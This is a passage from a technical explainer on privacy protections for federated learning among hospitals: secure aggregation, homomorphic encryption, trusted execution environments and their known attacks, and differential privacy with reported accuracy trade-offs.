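The check in step 4 depends on a high enough threshold. Suppose each of ten hospitals signs the list it received and continues only if six hospitals have signed the same list. A dishonest server with two accomplices could show one list to four honest hospitals and another to the remaining four. The accomplices would sign both lists, and each would reach six signatures. With a threshold of seven, this fails. In general, if $m$ of $n$ data holders may collude with the server, the threshold $t$ has to satisfy

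$$2t > n + m$$

A threshold of seven also means that the round fails if more than three of the ten hospitals drop out. This conflict is most severe in cross-device federations, because phones drop out constantly. *FederBoost* assumes that its participants are large organisations that stay online, so it omits most of the steps for handling dropouts. A hospital network could do the same and repeat the round when a hospital's connection fails.

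The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten participants to 499,500 for a thousand. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) describes an improvement by Bell and colleagues in which each participant shares masks only with a small group of neighbours, whose size grows with the logarithm of the total number of participants. This reduces the number of pairs, but leaves a participant's update unprotected if all of its neighbours collude with the server.

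### Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation

Homomorphic encryption also lets a server add numbers it cannot read. The server performs a calculation on encrypted numbers, and whoever has the secret key decrypts only the result. Powers of two show why this is possible. If the hospitals send $2^5$, $2^7$ and $2^9$, the server can multiply them:

$$2^5 \times 2^7 \times 2^9 = 2^{21}$$

The exponent of the product is the sum of the updates. Anyone can read the exponent from a power of two, so real schemes add randomness and make the exponent impossible to recover without the key.

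The protection depends on who holds that key. If the server has it, the server can decrypt each update separately, so the encryption doesn't protect against the server's operator. If all the hospitals have the same key but the server doesn't, any hospital that obtains another's message can decrypt it. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) criticises a scheme for giving every participant the secret key, which made the scheme faster but sacrificed the privacy of each participant's gradient. A federation can instead split the key so that several hospitals have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

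Homomorphic encryption adds much more overhead than masking. In Paillier's scheme, which allows encrypted numbers to be added, a 2,048-bit key turns each number into one of 4,096 bits. A 32-bit parameter becomes 128 times as large, so a 4-megabyte update would grow to 512 megabytes. Packing several parameters into one encrypted number reduces this growth considerably. Masked numbers stay close to their original size. Ay and colleagues found heavy computation to be the main drawback of cryptographic methods in biomedical research.

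Multi-party computation is the general term for protocols in which several parties calculate a result from inputs they keep secret from one another. Secure aggregation is a special case that only computes sums. A common general design uses two servers. Each hospital splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. An update of 5 might become 63 and −58, an update of 7 might become −20 and 27, and an update of 9 might become 14 and −5. One server adds its parts to get 57, and the other gets −36. Adding these two results gives 21, the sum of the three updates, and neither server learns any hospital's update.

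The two servers can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, which pairwise masks do not allow. A federation might use this to detect sabotage, since secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates (discussed in "Poisoned updates and robust aggregation"). Unlike addition, these operations require the servers to exchange messages. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, report that an earlier scheme of this kind took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round with 32 data holders. At that speed, 100 rounds would take 17 days. They reduced the time by comparing compressed versions of the updates.

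| Method | Who holds the secrets | Main cost | Who can expose one update by colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with masks | Each pair shares a seed, and all participants hold shares of the keys | Setting up keys between pairs; several rounds of messages | The server and enough data holders to reach the threshold |
| Homomorphic encryption, common key | Every data holder | Large messages and slow arithmetic | The server and any one data holder |
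| Homomorphic encryption, split key | Several parties, each with part of the key | The same, plus joint decryption | The server and enough key holders to decrypt |
| Computation by two servers | Each server holds one part of every update | Low for sums, very high for comparisons | The two servers |

For most hospital federations that only need a sum, masks are the most efficient choice. Two servers make sense if two organisations with no reason to collude can run them. Whether they have such a reason is a legal and commercial judgement, because the mathematics doesn't prevent the two operators from exchanging files.

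### Small federations and invented participants

In a federation of two hospitals, secure aggregation can't hide either hospital's update from the other. If the sum is 12 and hospital A's update was 5, hospital B's must have been 7. With three hospitals, A and B can calculate C's update if they share their own. The same holds for every method in the table, because the subtraction uses only the correct result and the colluders' own data. The protocol still hides the updates from an outside server, which may be the hospitals' main concern. To protect the hospitals from one another, a federation needs more independent members or noise in the sum.

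Subtraction can also work across rounds. If A, B and C produce 21 in one round and A and B alone produce 12 in the next, the difference of 9 is C's update, provided that A's and B's updates have not changed. In normal training they do change, because the model changes between rounds. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) discusses an attack by Lam and colleagues that separates individual updates this way. The attack works only if the server sends the same model in every round and knows who took part in each, and the data holders train on exactly the same data every time. Hospitals with fixed datasets could meet the last condition more easily than phones could. They can protect themselves by refusing to train on a model they have already received.

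A dishonest server can also learn a participant's update by inventing other participants, even when the protocol works correctly. If nine of ten participants are fake, the server knows their updates and can subtract them from the sum to get the tenth. The fake participants also hold secret shares, which help the server reach the threshold.

The remedy is to verify identities independently of the server. Each hospital signs its messages with a key that a trusted authority has certified, and the others reject unsigned messages. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* also recommends signed lists of participants, which prevent the server from showing different lists to different data holders. Hospitals that know one another can compare the list with their contract. Nobody can do that for a million phones, so the phones have to trust whoever certifies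 them.

This remedy fails if the server's operator also issues the certificates. In NVIDIA FLARE's original procedure, a project administrator creates all the credentials. If that administrator also runs the server, certified identities offer no protection against invented hospitals. A consortium that relies on secure aggregation should have different organisations run the server and issue the certificates.

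### A server that sends different models

Secure aggregation hides each data holder's update, but that update depends on the model the server sent. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can use this to recover one data holder's update, however many others take part. The server sends the normal model to its target and sends everyone else an altered model that makes their updates zero. In the example, the server would receive a sum of 0 + 0 + 9 and learn C's update exactly.

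The attack would work even against a perfect aggregation protocol, since it does not need to break any encryption. In a less conspicuous version, the server alters the behaviour of only a few parameters and learns whether the target's data have a particular property, such as including a certain record. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation gives a "false sense of security". This is fair for a server willing to tamper with models, but it goes too far for an honest-but-curious operator or a thief who copies the server's stored messages, since neither can separate the updates afterwards.

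*Flamingo* (2023) describes a low-overhead remedy that requires no extra messages between data holders. Each data holder combines the seed for its masks with a hash of the model it received. If all of them received the same model, their masks match and cancel. If C received a different model, the masks it shares with A and B do not cancel, and the server gets a meaningless number.

The hash does not help if the server sends the same harmful model to everyone. Guo and colleagues tested an attack in which the server adds a layer designed for the attack to the start of the model. It recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even in batches of 64, which shows that a malicious server can learn much more than one that follows the protocol. When many updates are summed, such an attack may not reveal whose image it is, but the image itself may show a face or a name.

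Researchers disagree about how serious this threat is. Du et al. and Guo et al. consider it impractical because a data holder can easily notice an added layer or unusual parameters. *Hear No Evil* (2025) supports them with a detector that analyses a model's parameters before local training begins, and argues that with such checks in place, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. *ARES* (2026) weakens this argument by presenting a malicious-server attack that works on large batches without changing the model's structure, so a data holder that only looks for added layers would miss it. *Hear No Evil* appeared nine months earlier and could not have tested its detector on that attack.

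These checks also protect only the data holders that run them. OpenFL comes closest to including them by design, since participants agree on the model's code before training and would notice a new layer, but the parameter values still come from the server. A hospital could compare each new model with the previous one and the sum of the updates, but it would need to get that sum from a source other than the server. The aggregation could also run in hardware that lets the hospitals verify the server's program (see "Protected hardware for training and aggregation").

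### Sums that reveal a record

Even with an honest server, many participants and a perfect protocol, the sum can disclose private data. The simplest case is a parameter that only one hospital's records affect. If C is the only hospital with patients who take a certain drug, A and B contribute zero to the parameters for that drug's name, so the sum for those parameters is C's update. Shrikanth and colleagues give a more general example. Their attacker recovers exact sentences using only the average that every participant receives, so secure aggregation does not hinder the attack.

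Secure aggregation can fail to hide which hospital a record came from, a protection that some of its defenders expect even if the sum reveals the record itself. Owkin, a French company that uses federated learning in medical research, showed this in *Defending against attacks on federated learning using secure aggregation* (2023). In the paper, an honest-but-curious attacker recovers records from the combined updates and groups those that come from the same centre. The attack does not name the centre, but if one group contains, say, only children, a participant could easily guess which hospital it belongs to.

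The attack works only if the model's first layer connects every input to every neuron, each centre takes more than two local steps between aggregations, and the attacker knows quite precisely what the data look like. Models for tables of laboratory values or gene activity often have such a first layer, but models for scans usually do not. The condition on local steps is a problem for hospitals because the studies of images recommend taking more local steps.

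Owkin proposes that each centre count how many of its records influence each neuron and set that neuron's update to zero if there are too few. This resembles DataSHIELD's minimum cell count, applied to neurons instead of table cells, and Owkin reports that it did not reduce the model's performance. Each centre can apply the rule without trusting the server or its partners. However, both rules block a known attack and don't guarantee protection against one that uses a different calculation on the same sum.

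## Protected hardware for training and aggregation

Secure aggregation protects updates by making them unreadable to the coordinating server. A trusted execution environment instead lets the server receive readable updates, but only inside a protected part of the machine that even the machine's operator should be unable to access. The sandboxes that hospitals use for researchers' code serve the opposite purpose of protecting the machine from the program. Intel's SGX protects a section of one program, called an enclave, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine.

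### From encrypted memory to a released key

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the first three of these steps on AMD's server processors. The fourth step makes the others useful to a federation.

1. A security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for the virtual machine. The chip encrypts data on its way to the memory modules, so the operator's software sees only scrambled bytes. The hardware also detects attempts by that software to swap or replace them.
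2. Before the program starts, the security processor computes a hash of its initial contents, called the measurement.
3. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement. The signing key derives from values that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacturing, and anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. Engineers call this remote attestation.
4. Whoever holds a secret, such as a hospital with an update, compares the measurement with the expected one and releases the secret only if they match.

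Suppose ten hospitals have approved an aggregation program whose measurement begins with 4c91. The operator then adds a line that saves every update to disk. The altered program's measurement begins with e07b, so the hospitals' software sends it no updates.

The hospitals also need to know that the report comes from the machine they are talking to. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning* describes the usual solution, in which the protected program creates a pair of encryption keys and puts a hash of the public one in the signed report. The private key stays inside the program, so a different machine cannot take over the connection. OpenFL uses Gramine to run inside SGX without changes to its code.

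The measurement may cover less than a hospital would expect. According to NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, AMD's measurement includes only the firmware by default. An extra setting adds the core of the operating system and the files it loads at start-up, but not the application on the disk. NVIDIA therefore encrypts the disk and places a small program among the measured start-up files. This program requests attestation, and a separate service releases the disk's key only if the measurement matches. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* warns that without such a design, attestation cannot detect changes made to the application before launch.

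### Protecting updates on the server and models at the hospital

Protected hardware on the coordinating server hides individual updates from the operator while letting the program compute with them. *Confidential Federated Computations* explains that Google adopted it partly because cryptographic protocols among many parties are hard to scale and vulnerable to fake participants. Google first used the approach to discover new words typed on its Gboard keyboard, and Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* links to the published source code. Publishing the code matters because the hardware's measurement of a program is of little use unless somebody can match it to code they can read.

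Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a later system that runs a language model inside the protected area to answer questions about people's conversations with AI tools, such as whether a user is frustrated. A protocol that only computes sums could not do this. Google's analysts receive only combined answers with noise added.

Protected hardware at the data holder's site mainly protects the analyst. A company that sends a valuable model to a hospital may worry that someone there will copy it. In FLARE's design, the hospital runs a sealed virtual machine that nobody can log in to, and a firewall blocks all connections except those on an approved list. Only the project administrator can download the trained model, and the hospital cannot override that rule.

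This arrangement requires the hospital to connect its patient data to a machine it cannot inspect. To address this risk, in NVIDIA's design reviewers approve all the code beforehand and the machine accepts no new code at run time. The hospital should therefore take part in the review. It must also trust the person who builds the sealed machine, the computer used for the build and the key service, because NVIDIA assumes that all three are trustworthy.

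The feature is still a technical preview. It works with AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors on an organisation's own premises, and a separate option runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. NVIDIA plans to add support for Intel TDX in late 2026.

OpenFL can protect both the server and the data holders. Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* demonstrates this with brain scans. Each data holder registers its dataset with a central service, the governor, and votes on the training plan. The data holder's enclave then checks a hash of the local data against the plan, and Intel's attestation service issues the enclave a token before training begins. This lets the partners check for evidence that a data holder used the agreed program and the registered dataset, which they couldn't do otherwise. They still can't tell whether the dataset's labels are correct. Intel makes the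 processors and runs the attestation service, so this setup depends heavily on one company.

### What a matching report proves

A matching report shows that a genuine chip started a particular program. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior", because a program with a hidden backdoor gets an equally valid report.

For example, a FLARE server with the FOBS flaw could have produced a valid report and still run a malicious participant's code inside the protected area, where the decrypted updates were held.

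*VerifiableFL* (2024) notes that the hardware measures the program when it is deployed, so the attestation report describes the program only at that moment. FLARE repeats its attestation during training, but AMD's measurement still describes the initial state, so a repeated report could look the same after a break-in.

Nor does attestation make the output harmless. An average gradient that reveals sentences reveals the same ones if an enclave computed it.

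### Side channels and a software attack on AMD's root secret

A side channel is an indirect clue to what a program is doing, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. The protected program shares parts of the processor with the operator's software, so the operator can still see some clues even though the data are encrypted. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, which found that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data this way. Intel says developers can prevent the leak by following its guidance on writing software.

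That is easier for some programs than for others. Adding complete arrays of numbers in a fixed order accesses the same memory locations whatever the numbers are, but a program that looks up a row for each word in a document accesses locations that depend on the words. A hospital also can't assume that every machine learning library follows Intel's guidance.

Weaknesses in a chip's firmware can undermine attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret can forge attestation reports. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a federation should check which processor generation a report comes from as well as whether its signature is valid.

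### Physical attacks published in 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Memory type | Affected technology | Equipment cost | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
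| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the weakness lies in the hardware architecture and has no easy fix. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they took their key from a machine "in fully trusted status". *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. It notes that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, so the fall in price matters as much as the technical result.

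The manufacturers regard these attacks as outside the protection they offer. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel leaves its earlier position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors.

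This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose owner has no interest in the data, but less reassuring for a model owner whose partner keeps the server in its own building. FLARE's design for on-premises use aims to protect a model from the owner of the host machine, and NVIDIA lists insiders with physical access among the risks. However, AMD's guarantees for the underlying hardware exclude physical attacks. The hardware would still stop a curious administrator with ordinary software access, but it cannot be relied on to stop a determined hospital with physical access to the server.

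An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, so the theft can also affect people who never use the machine the key came from. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Intel's technology, and their setup also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors. A hospital that accepts any genuine Intel chip therefore relies on the physical security of every such chip, wherever it is.

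One remedy is to accept only particular processors in known, secure locations. This is awkward for a network that anyone may join, but a federation of ten hospitals with one server might need a list of only 11 machines. The list would not protect against an attack on one of those machines.

### Rollback and the DIST-FL design

Even if the chip protects a running program perfectly, the operator still starts and stops the program, stores its saved data and carries its messages. The operator can therefore restore an older saved state (called rollback) or withhold some messages.

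*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined five earlier designs for aggregation in protected hardware. In all five, an operator could influence which updates entered the average. In four, the operator could also aggregate the same round again with different participants and subtract the results to isolate one update. The exception, a Google design, records its progress in a ledger.

DIST-FL replaces the single server with several, each with its own protected hardware. The servers share a ledger in which they can add entries but not change past ones, so a server that returns to an old state no longer matches the record. To save time, the leading server adds up the updates and records only the encrypted result. With 50 updates of 13.1 megabytes each, it records 13.1 megabytes instead of 655.

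A second mechanism, called Proof-of-Input, deals with withheld messages. The leader lists the updates it has received, and the other servers supply any that are missing. For a system that tolerates $f$ dishonest servers, the requirements are

$$n = 2f + 1 \text{ servers}, \qquad \text{reports from at least } f + 1$$

With three servers, at most one may be dishonest, and aggregation needs reports from two. So at least one of those two is honest and can supply an update that the leader left out.

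Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 simulated data holders. In one test, the operator excluded data holders with pictures of trucks. The model from a single protected server then classified 12.5% of truck pictures correctly, compared with 84.0% for DIST-FL. When the operator instead reduced the number of participants, the accuracies were 72% and 86.6%. The researchers say these tests ran for 30 rounds, but they also report 86.6% for 1,000 rounds of normal training, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

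DIST-FL's protection roughly doubles the training time of a single protected server. DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, while the single server took 1,210 seconds to reach 84.2%. The delay per round was 1.7 times as long for a 0.9-megabyte model and about twice as long for a 13.1-megabyte one. The paper's abstract says DIST-FL matches a single server's performance, which is true of accuracy but not of speed. DIST-FL was still much faster than recording every update, which took 142 seconds per round for the largest model. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL for the smallest model but took about four times as long for larger ones.

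DIST-FL assumes that attackers cannot extract secrets from the hardware, so it offers no defence against side channels or the physical attacks. It also needs a majority of honest servers. The experiment used three data centres of one public cloud, whose provider could control every server. A federation that wants the full benefit needs separate operators, much as it would for two-server computation.

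### A chip maker or enough honest participants

Secure aggregation and protected hardware can both hide individual updates from a server's operator, but they ask the data holders to trust different people.

| | Protected hardware | Secure aggregation with masks |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold | The chip maker's keys and firmware are sound, and nobody tampers with an accepted machine | The cryptography is sound, and too few participants collude with the server to reach the threshold |
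| What the server can compute | Any approved program | Sums |
| Where readable updates exist | At the data holder and inside the protected area | At the data holder |

Asad and colleagues point out that in a commercial cloud, one company usually runs both the software and the data centre. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious software operator, but its design assumes that whoever runs the data centre is trustworthy. If that assumption is wrong, an attacker may be able to read every update the server handles. If clients mask their updates, an attacker who copies the server's data gets only sums.

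Ay and colleagues classify protected hardware as a mature defence against insiders during training, but also place it among emerging approaches that lack full end-to-end assurance. The second description fits federated learning better because FLARE's integration is a preview and DIST-FL is a prototype.

Google now combines cryptography with protected hardware, as *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones then help decrypt only the total, with noise added. The server runs inside protected hardware, which gives participants evidence that it is using the published code. If the hardware fails, the cryptography still hides each contribution. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to find new side channels, which is a good reason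 not to rely on the hardware alone.

With this combination, the server can no longer easily inspect individual updates for sabotage. A federation that needs this inspection can use protected hardware alone, preferably in a data centre that no participant owns.

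## Differential privacy

Secure aggregation and protected hardware limit who can see individual updates, but they don't change the finished model, which every participant receives. Membership inference uses a model to try to determine whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It often works because models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

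*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a test on Texas 100, a standard set of 67,330 hospital records. The researchers trained a small neural network on 10,000 records and used its errors to distinguish those records from ones it had not been trained on. Given one of each, the attack ranked the training record as more likely to have been used 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained the network centrally, but secure aggregation would not remove such a leak from a federated model.

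Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the model itself depends only slightly on any one person or data holder.

### The definition

A randomised program $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of results $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

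With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ (about 1.1) and $\delta = 0$, one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of three. If a result has a probability of 10% without a patient's record, its probability with the record is between 3.3% and 30%. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the patient took part can end up at most 75% sure.

The second parameter, $\delta$, allows a small exception. A program that published the entire dataset once in 100,000 runs could satisfy the definition with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, so $\delta$ has to be very small.

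The definition also limits membership inference. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the limit as

$$\text{members correctly identified} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{non-members wrongly identified} + \delta$$

where both quantities are proportions. Take an attack that wrongly identifies 1% of non-members. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ it can find at most 3% of members, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ at most 7.4%. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the formula gives 148%, which is practically no limit.

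Further calculations on the noisy result cannot weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only what can be learned about a person because they took part. If a model shows that smokers have a higher risk of cancer, it reveals something about every smoker, including those who were never in the data.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics*, trained a model to forecast COVID-19 cases in Germany's 400 counties, with each county as a data holder. They used the standard federated procedure:

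1. Each selected county measures the length of its update and shrinks the update if it exceeds a limit $S$. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This is called clipping.
2. The server adds the clipped updates. One county can now change the sum by at most $S$.
3. The server adds a random number to each parameter and divides by the expected number of participants. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $c \times S$, where $c$ is the noise multiplier.
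4. A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total epsilon over all rounds.

In the simplest form of accounting, the epsilons of all rounds are added together, so 75 rounds at 0.1 each give a total of 7.5. Modern accounting methods give smaller provable totals for the same noise. Selecting participants at random also lowers the total, because a county that may not have taken part in a round is harder to detect. Kerkouche and colleagues selected each county with a probability of 25% per round. Over 75 rounds, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, they needed a noise multiplier of 4.88 for an epsilon of 2 and 27.5 for an epsilon of 0.3.

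The cost depends heavily on the number of participants. Suppose they clip their updates to length 1 and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the sum. The noise in the average is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.001 \text{ with 1,000 participants}, \qquad \frac{1}{10} = 0.1 \text{ with ten}$$

An update of length 1, spread evenly over a million parameters, changes each by 0.001. The noise is therefore as large as a typical change in the bigger federation and 100 times as large in the federation of ten hospitals. Some of the noise cancels over many rounds, but the ten hospitals have far more of it to overcome.

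They also lose the benefit of random selection if all of them take part in every round. An epsilon of 2 over 75 rounds would then need a noise multiplier of about 17 instead of 4.88, according to the standard formula for normally distributed noise.

In the study that ran the Texas 100 test, this kind of noise prevented convergence when five data holders trained a model on industrial data. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any private federated estimate, so better algorithms can't eliminate all of the loss of accuracy.

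Even tens of thousands of participants may be too few for a large model. In *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition*, Pelikan, Azam and colleagues (2023), most of them at Apple, trained a model with 250 million parameters on recordings from 34,753 speakers, treating each speaker as a data holder. Its word error rate was 19.1% without noise, and 20.4% and 23.7% at two levels of noise. The paper's summary gives epsilons of 7.2 and 4.5 for the noisy versions, but these assume that there are about 70 million and 7 million users, respectively, and that accuracy stays the same. For the speakers in the experiment, the epsilons were about 120 million and 11 million.

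### One patient or one hospital

A differential privacy guarantee can protect a single record or all of one data holder's records. On phones, each data holder is usually one person, so holder-level protection is the natural choice. Among hospitals, holder-level protection hides whether an entire hospital took part, which is more than most patients need and requires the large amounts of noise calculated above.

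Record-level protection hides one patient's record among the others at the same hospital. The hospital clips the gradient of each record and adds noise at every training step, before anything leaves its machines. The noise has to hide one record among thousands instead of one hospital among ten. The hospital's update can still reveal facts about the hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high rate of HIV. *HIV-PrivFed* uses record-level protection for HIV risk prediction, with 13 European cities as data holders.

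If epsilon is set at 1 per record, a patient with five records is only guaranteed an epsilon of 5, which is weaker protection. Differential privacy also works less well for small hospitals. In *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), splitting the same data among 3, 5 and 10 data holders lowered accuracy and raised epsilon.

Definitions of "differ in one person's data" vary as well. Some programs compare datasets with and without a record, while others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. Cebere and colleagues note that replacing a record can change a sum by twice as much as adding or removing one. Two platforms that both report an epsilon of 2 may therefore offer different protection.

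### Who adds the noise

In the German study, the server adds the noise, so the guarantee protects against people who see only the combined model, including other counties. Kerkouche and colleagues state that the guarantee does not protect against an honest-but-curious server, and suggest adding secure aggregation if the participants don't trust the operator.

A data holder can instead add enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. This also protects the update from the operator, but the noise from all the data holders accumulates. If each of $n$ data holders adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$.

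Secure aggregation lets each data holder add less noise. If each of the $n$ holders adds noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1.

| Where the noise comes from | Noise in the average, 10 holders | Noise in the average, 1,000 holders | Covers the server's operator | Covers other data holders and users of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 0.1 | 0.001 | No | Yes |
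| Each data holder, full amount | 0.32 | 0.032 | Yes | Yes |
| Each data holder, a share, with secure aggregation | 0.1 | 0.001 | Yes, unless too many data holders collude | Yes, with the same condition |

Colluding participants can subtract their own shares of the noise. If four of ten do so, the remaining noise has 77% of the intended standard deviation, so each participant should add somewhat more than its share. Participants who drop out reduce the noise in the same way.

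Shared noise also helps against the attack that Pasquini and colleagues described, in which a malicious server makes every update zero except the target's. The other data holders still add their shares of the noise, so the server receives the target's update with the full amount of noise. Fake participants add no noise, however, so the federation still has to verify identities.

### Accuracy in medical and language tasks

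Kerkouche and colleagues tested their forecasts on two one-month periods and repeated each experiment 15 times. The table shows the average percentage error of forecasts seven days ahead.

| Epsilon | Noise multiplier | Error, November 2020 | Error, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27.5 | about 11,100% | about 9,600% |
| 0.5 | 16.88 | about 1,500% | about 1,200% |
| 1 | 8.98 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.88 | 25.6% | 23.6% |
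| No noise | 0 | 23.4% | 18.2% |

Between 0.5 and 2, the forecasts go from useless to nearly as good as those without noise. But each county could have forecast with the average of its own last seven days, without sharing any data. The errors would have been 24.2% and 20.0%, lower than the private model's in both periods. The study gives a county little reason to join, though it is good evidence of how much noise reduces accuracy with 400 participants.

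Other studies report usable accuracy at an epsilon of 1. *Fed-XLM-R*, a system that sorts mental-health messages by urgency, reached an accuracy of 0.883 at this level, compared with 0.920 without privacy protection. Its accuracy fell to 0.806 at an epsilon of 0.1. The system applies differential privacy only to adapters (small sets of added parameters), which probably helps accuracy because less of the model receives noise.

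*An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025) tested its framework on 1,600 chest X-rays, split equally among four data holders. Half of the images came from COVID-19 patients. Accuracy rose from 0.817 at an epsilon of 1 to 0.857 at an epsilon of 16, with a margin of 0.023 on each figure, so part of the difference could be chance.

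*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) used general language tasks to test a method in which each data holder adds its own noise. Accuracy on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, was 82.9% at an epsilon of 2 and 85.4% at an epsilon of 10.

By contrast, *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that privacy budgets (epsilon) below 1 typically make complex risk prediction no better than guessing. The studies protect different units and use different models, so their epsilon values are not directly comparable.

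The starting model also affects how much performance is lost under differential privacy. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) measured this without federation, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A model pretrained on everyday photographs fell from 88.8 to 74.5 at an epsilon of 1, while one pretrained on the medical collection MIMIC fell only from 90.0 to 83.9 at a stricter epsilon of 0.7. A hospital federation may therefore gain more from a suitable public medical model than from a looser privacy budget.

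Most of these medical results come from simulations. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* reports splitting one dataset artificially and running each experiment once, and cautions that differences of one or two percentage points may mean nothing.

Average accuracy can also hide larger losses for some groups. A rare condition affects few updates, so noise can easily obscure what the model would have learned about it. Ay and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced performance on imbalanced data. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a study of hypertension prediction, low epsilons worsened results more for people without hypertension than for those with it. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in slides on the draft of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy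 can create or amplify systemic bias.

### What "supports differential privacy" leaves out

A platform can truthfully claim to support differential privacy whatever value of epsilon it uses. NIST finalised its guidelines in March 2025 partly because organisations lacked standards for judging such claims. *FedMamba-IoMT* notes that healthcare researchers have no agreed limit for epsilon and that recent studies use values from 0.1 to 10.

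Some papers set epsilon, the privacy budget, much higher. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* defends a value of about 13.4 as a practical compromise, citing about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 US census. At 13.4, one person's data can change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 660,000. The noise may still stop many real attacks, but the formal guarantee is very weak, and other organisations' use of large budgets does not strengthen it. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) tested budgets from 100 to 2,000, well above the 60 used in the French hospital trial.

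A small reported ε can also be misleading. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) reports results for "ε = 0.01" and "ε = 0.1", values that would normally mean very strong privacy. But its formula multiplies the noise by ε, so 0.01 means less noise and weaker protection than 0.1.

The total also has to cover every use of the same records. If a hospital's patients appear in five studies, each with an epsilon of 2, simple addition gives 10, and the permitted factor rises from about 7 to about 22,000. A privacy accountant that resets to zero for each study reports 2 every time. This is reasonable for new patients, but it leaves out the earlier losses of patients whose records are reused. A hospital that enforces one lifetime budget may use it up, much as ordinary analyses did in the DataSHIELD experiment.

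Researchers usually train a model many times to choose its settings, and Pelikan and colleagues point out that this tuning also uses up the privacy budget. Kerkouche and colleagues could repeat their experiments freely because they used published case counts. A federation with confidential records would have to tune on public or invented data, or count the trial runs against its budget.

### Errors in noise and arithmetic

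The privacy proof assumes perfect random numbers and exact arithmetic. An attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it to recover the true result. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) concludes that the method needs random numbers of similar quality to those used in cryptography, and estimates that the 2020 US census would need about 90 terabytes of them.

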